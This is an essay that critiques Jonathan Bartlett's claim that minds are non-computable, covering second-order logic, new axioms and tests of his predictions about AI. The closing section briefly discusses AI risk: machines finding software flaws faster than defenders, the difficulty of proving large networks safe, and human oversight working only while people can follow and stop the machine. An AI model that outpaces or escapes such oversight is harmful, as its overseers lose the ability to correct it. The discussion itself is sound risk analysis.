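Turing's later writings suggest a different account, which Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, calls the multi-machine picture. At each stage a mind is equivalent to some Turing machine, and learning a new method of proof makes it equivalent to a different one. No single stage does anything non-mechanical, though the whole series might. Gödel observed that if the overall plan of such a series is mechanical, a single machine is equivalent to all of it. Copeland argues that the plan is not mechanical if people could in principle settle every question about numbers, but nobody knows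 whether they could. After the war, Turing looked for the source of new methods in learning, mistakes and random variation, and he thought a machine was capable of all three.

### Second-order logic

Bartlett's comparison with second-order logic has some basis. In 1888 Richard Dedekind showed that any two structures satisfying a few axioms about numbers and all sets of numbers have the same form as the natural numbers. Every truth of arithmetic is therefore a second-order consequence of these axioms. Since no program can list exactly those truths, no system of checkable proofs captures all of second-order logic.

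Proof assistants, the programs that check mathematical proofs, use Leon Henkin's weaker reading of second-order logic. On this reading, "every set" can mean every set in some narrower collection, as long as that collection includes the sets that formulas can define, whereas on the full reading it means every set whatever. *Changing a semantics* (2014) shows that second-order logic on Henkin's reading has a complete proof system and a translation into a first-order logic with two sorts of object, individuals and sets.

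*HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that has infinitely many individuals but in which a standard axiom of infinity is false. According to the axiom, some function sends different individuals to different individuals but leaves out at least one, as adding one does with the natural numbers. On the full reading, any infinite collection has such a function, but this model includes so few functions that it has none.

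Bartlett is therefore right that a computer's proofs do not cover all of second-order logic, but wrong about how the software works. Proof assistants accept second-order statements in general, not just a selected subset, and some provers reason about them directly. In *Hammering Higher Order Set Theory*, Brown, Kaliszyk and colleagues (2025) used automated provers to shorten a formal development that includes a proof that the square root of two is irrational. The higher-order provers needed no significant translation, although first-order provers were often enough for individual steps.

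The extra expressive power can also help a computer in practice. George Boolos described an inference that has a short second-order proof, but whose shortest ordinary first-order proof is too long for anyone to write down. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, use this example to show students what higher-order logic offers, even for automated proof search.

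Human mathematicians face the same limit. *First-Order Logic Investigation of Relativity Theory with an Emphasis on Accelerated Observers* (2010) reports the logician Jouko Väänänen's argument that everything eventually comes down to writing proofs in a computable system of inference. People may still *mean* every set whatever and understand something the proofs leave out, as a defender of Bartlett might say, but this has not helped them to recognise second-order truths without proof. For example, one second-order sentence is true on every full interpretation if and only if Georg Cantor's continuum hypothesis is true, that is, if no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory do not settle the hypothesis, and mathematicians do not agree on whether it is true.

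### The well-ordering challenge

Step 6 rests partly on the idea that second-order statements require infinitely many comparisons. But so does the first-order statement that every number is smaller than its successor, if it is checked case by case. People avoid this by giving a finite proof that covers all the cases, and computers can do the same, as the programs in the Busy Beaver project did.

Bartlett's challenge about well-ordering combines three tasks. One of them, stating the principle, is easy. Pakhomov and colleagues write it as a single line of symbols, which a computer can store and manipulate like any other.

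Another option is to derive the well-ordering principle from induction, the rule that a property belongs to every natural number if 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. Suppose that a set of natural numbers has no least member. Then 0 is not in it, since 0 would be the least. If none of the numbers up to n is in it, n + 1 is not in it either, since n + 1 would then be the least. By induction, no number is in the set, so it is empty. Every non-empty set of natural numbers therefore has a least member. A proof assistant can easily check this argument.

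Bartlett rules this out by adding that the program must not use "any other second-order logic operation", which excludes induction for every set. But without such induction, a person cannot derive the principle either. Even all the first-order truths about the natural numbers together do not imply the principle, because they also hold in some structures with extra "numbers", among which one can count down forever without reaching a least.

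Induction itself still needs to be justified. People might say that it is part of what they mean by "natural number", or that it is obvious once they picture reaching every number from 0 by repeatedly adding one. It is fair to ask whether a computer could have reasons like these for accepting a principle, rather than merely using it. But that question is about understanding and justification, and the halting problem does not help answer it.

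### Changing the ground rules

Bartlett calls the axioms discussed so far "dependent", meaning that a system implies them but one cannot deduce them within it. He contrasts them with "independent" axioms, which set a system's ground rules. His example is non-Euclidean geometry, which replaces some of Euclid's axioms. Euclid's geometry allows exactly one parallel to a given line through a point not on it. In the 1820s and 1830s, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky developed a geometry that allows more than one.

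This example fits badly with Bartlett's definition of an axiom as a foundational truth, because the two geometries contradict each other if they describe the same space. A mathematician who swaps one parallel axiom for another is choosing what to study, not discovering a truth that a machine missed. The swap is also easy to automate. Benzmüller and colleagues have students change an axiom and use a program to search for a model in which an earlier theorem fails.

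It is harder to see which changes are worth pursuing, since most sets of axioms are inconsistent or dull. Turing deliberately left this out of his 1939 account of mathematical reasoning. In a footnote, he called the ability to distinguish interesting topics from others a "most important faculty", and said he was treating the mathematician's job as simply determining what is true or false. Bartlett's example is good evidence that this ability matters, but not that it is non-computable, because no theorem about halting concerns what is interesting.

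### A fixed stock of axioms

Bartlett himself raises the objection that people may have a fixed set of axioms and only be getting better at expressing them. In that case, they would eventually run out of axioms they could process, and computers might catch up. He replies that this would also mean "the end of science and mathematics". He thinks history suggests otherwise, because the great mathematical discoveries were discoveries of new axioms.

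But even without new axioms, there would always be more theorems to find. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many theorems, and no program can decide for every statement whether it is one of them. The axioms of standard set theory were largely in place by the 1920s, and most of the mathematics of the following century needed no others. Science would continue too, since it also depends on new observations.

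A fixed set of principles can even appear to grow when mathematicians add new concepts. Feferman, in *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, suggests that a finite number of principles may govern all mathematics while its vocabulary stays open. Induction, for example, applies to any property, including those nobody has thought of yet. If mathematicians add the concept of a true arithmetical statement, along with some basic rules for using it, they can show by induction that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true, and so that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic alone cannot prove this, but the principle of induction has not changed.

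Feferman calls his proposal speculative, and it does not explain where new concepts come from. Bartlett could say that only humans can supply them, but he would need to show that no program could introduce them. The history of mathematics is evidence of human inventiveness, but it cannot show this by itself. Like the record of halting questions that people have answered, it is finite, so it would look the same whether or not that inventiveness was computable.

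## The argument tested against what AI has done since 2019

Specific claims about what computers will never do are easier to test. Since 2019 Bartlett and his colleagues have made many such claims, about chatbots, cars, programming and creativity.

### Can a computer know when it is wrong?

On 31 December 2020, Mind Matters' *AI Dirty Dozen 2020 Part III* (2020) finished a countdown of the year's most overhyped AI stories, with Robert Marks as host and Bartlett and Holloway as guests. Number three was a news report that neural networks could now tell when people shouldn't trust them. According to the transcript in Mind Matters' *2020 Dirty Dozen Bingecast* (2021), Holloway brought up Gödel's second theorem, which he took to mean that a system that reliably tells true from false cannot tell you that it is reliable. Bartlett only made fun of the report's opening, an imagined scene in which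 the technique saves the world from Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

Bartlett had explained the research a month earlier, in Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Know When It Shouldn’t Be Trusted?* (2020). A neural network normally gives an answer without indicating how likely it is to be right. The network in this research also estimated its own uncertainty, which is greater when an input lies at or beyond the edges of its training data. Bartlett noted that earlier networks could do this too, but only with more processing power.

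Gödel's theorem has no bearing on such estimates. It concerns whether a formal system can prove its own consistency, whereas a confidence estimate is a statistical claim that anyone can check against results. If a network assigns 90% confidence to its label for each of a thousand images, about 900 of the labels should be correct. Holloway also cited Rice's theorem, which he summarised as saying that computers cannot, in general, know any non-trivial property of themselves. The theorem only rules out a program that correctly decides, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. A particular program can still estimate its own error rate well, and Holloway conceded on the podcast that this is probably possible in a constrained setting.

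His point about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network, was stronger. A tiny change to a photograph of a panda can make a network classify it as a gibbon with high confidence. This is a serious weakness in confidence estimates, but researchers found it by experiment, and it has nothing to do with incompleteness.

### Chatbots and recycled content

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Bartlett (2023) wrote in *Why ChatGPT Won't Replace Google* that "you can't code the human mind into algorithms" and that neither ChatGPT nor Google cares about the truth. But he argued that Google sends its users to pages by people who do care, while ChatGPT's users never leave the algorithm and get information that only has to sound true. In a follow-up, he described how GPT-3 and ChatGPT confidently made up sources, complete with realistic web addresses.

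The warning was reasonable, but the two products it was about have changed. ChatGPT can now search the web and link to what it finds, and Google puts AI-written summaries above many of its results. Neither change required anyone to code the human mind into an algorithm.

In "The Graying of the Art — and AI — World", from late 2022, Bartlett complained that films and television had become increasingly derivative. He contrasted them with the novels of Louis L'Amour, who could draw on vast personal experience. He applied a similar idea to AI in Mind Matters' *Framework for AI Legislation* (2024), where he wrote that AI is built on human content and "quickly devolves when it consumes its own content".

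That can happen when a model trains on its own unfiltered text, but it need not happen if an independent check separates good output from bad. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any human by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. The rules determine who wins, so the result of each game provided a check on the program's moves. A proof checker can provide the same kind of check in mathematics. Bartlett could point out that people supplied the rules of Go, much as they supply axioms. But the program developed its own strategies, some of which were new to professional players.

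### Self-driving cars

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 4 system needs no human help within a defined set of places and conditions, and a Level 5 system has no such limits (Engadget, *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*).

In October 2018 Bartlett told Mind Matters readers that the step from Level 4 to Level 5 was far harder than all the others combined, but he did not call it insurmountable. He went further in Mind Matters' *Self-Driving Cars* (2020), where he called it "a fundamental category mistake" to think that machines could act like humans, and predicted that companies aiming for an ever-expanding Level 4 would beat those aiming directly for Level 5. The summary of an article he published in early 2024 describes Level 4 city driving as an engineering problem and Level 5 as a philosophical one.

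His prediction has held up well for Waymo, the company he praised for choosing Level 4. Its cars drive with nobody in the driver's seat, but Engadget notes that they still count as Level 4. Waymo also agrees with Bartlett that careful engineering matters. The company warns against newer approaches promoted as quicker, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Axios notes, however, that strict safety standards would favour Waymo because of its head start in testing and driving data.

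The reasoning behind the prediction has held up less well. On the 2020 podcast, Bartlett based his doubts about Level 5 on the social side of city driving, such as drivers waving one another through or sometimes inventing an extra lane in heavy traffic. He did not think anyone could code a computer to understand all this, and he said that successful driverless cars kept to slow, easy streets where pedestrians were unlikely to appear suddenly. Waymo's cars now work in busy cities, among pedestrians and other drivers. They still make mistakes in unusual situations, but a good deal of what Bartlett expected a computer to be unable to handle has turned out to be an engineering problem.

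The halting problem does not make Level 5 impossible either. A Level 5 car has to drive wherever a competent human could, which does not require answering every question about programs. Any journey takes a limited time, and the car's sensors can produce only finitely many different sets of readings in that time. Some program therefore gives a suitable response in every case where a suitable response exists. Finding a practical one may be extremely hard, but that is also an engineering problem.

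### Incomplete specifications

Bartlett's June 2024 article for Mind Matters, "Will AI Replace Developers?", begins with a marketing employee he calls Frank, who built an application with a tool that requires no programming. The tool worked as designed, but Frank's application let anyone with a little technical knowledge retrieve every user's personal information, and the government of Singapore complained. Bartlett says he would not lose his job to an AI that could turn a complete and precise specification into software, because nobody has ever given him such a specification. He thinks a developer's most important task is to negotiate the specification, which means asking how people might abuse a feature, whether it conflicts with other features and what it will cost to maintain.

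This resembles his argument about axioms, with the specification as the axioms and the code as the theorems, although he doesn't make the comparison. He is persuasive about what programming involves. But a program can also ask a client whether strangers should be able to see users' addresses. Knowing to ask this takes experience of how software goes wrong, which Frank lacked even though he had a human mind.

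### Creativity by definition

Marks said on the 2020 podcast that AI will never be creative. In March 2021 he discussed the subject with the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, in an interview that appears in Mind Matters' *Why Human Creativity Is Not Computable*. Chaitin compared creativity to the paradox of the smallest uninteresting number, which is interesting because it is the smallest. He said that once you know how to do something, it is no longer creative, so a program for creativity would only make the activity mechanical. He still thought a mathematical theory of creativity might be possible. He can prove that most numbers are random without being certain that any particular number is, and someone might similarly prove theorems about creativity without having a recipe for it.

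Chaitin's paradox depends on what "creative" means. If nothing with a known method counts as creative, no program that people understand can be creative. But by that definition, a composer would also stop being creative once scientists worked out how her brain produced the music, even though the music would be just as good.

Marks preferred the Lovelace test, which he credited to Selmer Bringsjord. A program passes if it does something outside its programmer's intent or explanation, and Marks believed that none had. The result depends on what counts as an explanation, and neither a loose nor a strict standard measures creativity very well. Engineers can explain in general how they trained a neural network, and if that is enough, almost nothing the network does will pass. If they have to explain why it produced one particular sentence, they usually can't, so even dull sentences will pass.

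### The Riemann hypothesis as a halting question

Mathematics provides a better test, because a proof is correct or incorrect whatever we call the process that found it. A proof can also answer a halting question, as the Riemann hypothesis illustrates. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. It implies that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as one could expect.

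In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias showed that it is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers that a program can test. For each n, let σ(n) be the sum of the numbers that divide n, and let H be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n greater than 1,

σ(n) < H + exp(H) · log(H),

where exp is the exponential function and log is the natural logarithm. For n = 12, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28. H is about 3.103, and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so the inequality only just holds.

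A short program can test n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, calculating the right-hand side as precisely as needed, and stop at the first failure. The program runs forever if and only if the hypothesis is true. Proving the hypothesis therefore settles a halting question, whether a person or a computer finds the proof.

AI systems have helped to settle some halting questions in the Busy Beaver project. For example, a contributor used Claude to find a proof of a "beeping" Busy Beaver value. These results do not show that AI can answer every halting question, but Holloway's inference to the best explanation depends on people doing things that are hard to explain if their minds are programs. Human answers to halting questions need less of a special explanation as ordinary programs help to answer more of them.

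Bartlett could reply that the people involved supplied the insight and the AI systems did only the routine steps, which is how his 2014 model divides the work. Checking this would require identifying which ideas in each proof came from the person and which from the program. If the main idea of a proof came from the program, there would be nothing left in that proof for the oracle to explain.

### Who supplied the axioms?

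Bartlett's 2019 essay, written before these results, suggests another reply. He describes computers as theorem generators, and these results are theorems that follow from axioms people chose. They don't contradict his claim that humans supply the axioms.

Almost all human mathematics also consists of deriving theorems from existing axioms. Andrew Wiles did not need a new axiom to prove Fermat's last theorem. If computers can derive theorems, most of mathematicians' great achievements are no evidence that minds can do more than computers. Bartlett would have to rely on the much rarer occasions when someone introduces a new axiom or concept.

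He could also say that AI systems learn from human proofs and so borrow human insight. On the 2020 podcast, Holloway similarly described GPT as reproducing what other people had written, with "zero creativity". But a model that helps prove a new result, as Claude did in the Busy Beaver project, is not just reproducing someone else's proof. The new proof no doubt builds on earlier human work, as new human proofs do.

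Bartlett's argument would be weaker if an AI system proposed an axiom or concept that mathematicians adopted because it helped them. Concepts are the more practical test, since mathematicians rarely adopt new axioms. A case from 2021 comes close. Mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a neural network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from measurements of the geometry around it. They examined which measurements most affected the network's predictions, used them to define a new quantity called the natural slope, and proved a theorem relating it to the signature. The mathematicians had to turn the pattern the network detected, which people had missed, into a concept and work out what to prove.

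A clearer case would be one where the program defined the concept itself and mathematicians then used it for other problems. Mathematicians usually take years to adopt a concept, so recent AI proofs are hard to judge by this standard. If such a case arises, Bartlett could still say that the concept was implicit in the training data or the program, but he would then have to explain why human concepts are not implicit in what people have learned.

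Direct comparisons between people and AI systems have sometimes favoured Bartlett's side. In 2022 Bartlett reported on a study by more than 400 researchers in which the best humans beat the best AI systems in every category, though by the smallest margin on translation problems from a language olympiad. One would expect this result if computers lacked something that people have, but also if the models of the time weren't good enough yet, and results like these go out of date quickly. A test of set tasks is also weak evidence about who can introduce new axioms or concepts.

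### What the argument means for AI risk

Bartlett came closest to discussing AI risk in his 2024 Mind Matters essay on AI legislation. He thought "fear of the unknown" lay behind most calls for AI laws. He also suspected that Elon Musk, who had called for a pause in AI development, and Sam Altman, who had asked Congress for regulation, were trying to stop competitors from catching up. Bartlett proposed labels for AI-generated content, clear rules about who is responsible for a product's errors, and clearer copyright law. He wrote that none of this would limit the technology, because "AI is just a tool". He did not discuss whether AI might cause a catastrophe or escape human control, and he did not claim that the halting problem makes AI safe.

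On the 2020 podcast, Bartlett's colleague Marks said he considered nuclear weapons a greater threat to humanity than AI. Holloway, another colleague, compared an AI that keeps improving itself to a perpetual motion machine, arguing that it would have to create information from nothing. But an AI system that runs experiments gets new information from the results, just as a human researcher does. An AI also would not have to improve forever to become dangerous.

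Safety depends on whether a machine can outdo people at particular tasks, and the halting problem does not prevent that. Chess programs are subject to the halting problem and have beaten the best human players for decades. Breaking into computers is a more worrying example. No program can find every flaw in all software, but an attacker may need only one flaw in one program. A machine that finds such flaws faster than defenders can fix them is dangerous even if it misses infinitely many others.

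If anything, the theorems make the defenders' work harder. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it will ever do some harmful thing. Engineers can prove that particular programs are safe, especially programs designed with such proofs in mind, but these proofs are very hard to produce for large neural networks.

Bartlett's point about specifications is also a reason to worry about powerful AI. If clients cannot say completely and precisely what they want from a business application, developers will find it even harder to say what they want from a powerful AI system. A machine that merely does as it is told, as Bartlett says of ChatGPT, could then do great harm by following its instructions. In the article about developers, he advises keeping someone who understands software in charge. That is sensible, but it works only while that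 person can follow what the machine is doing and stop it in time.
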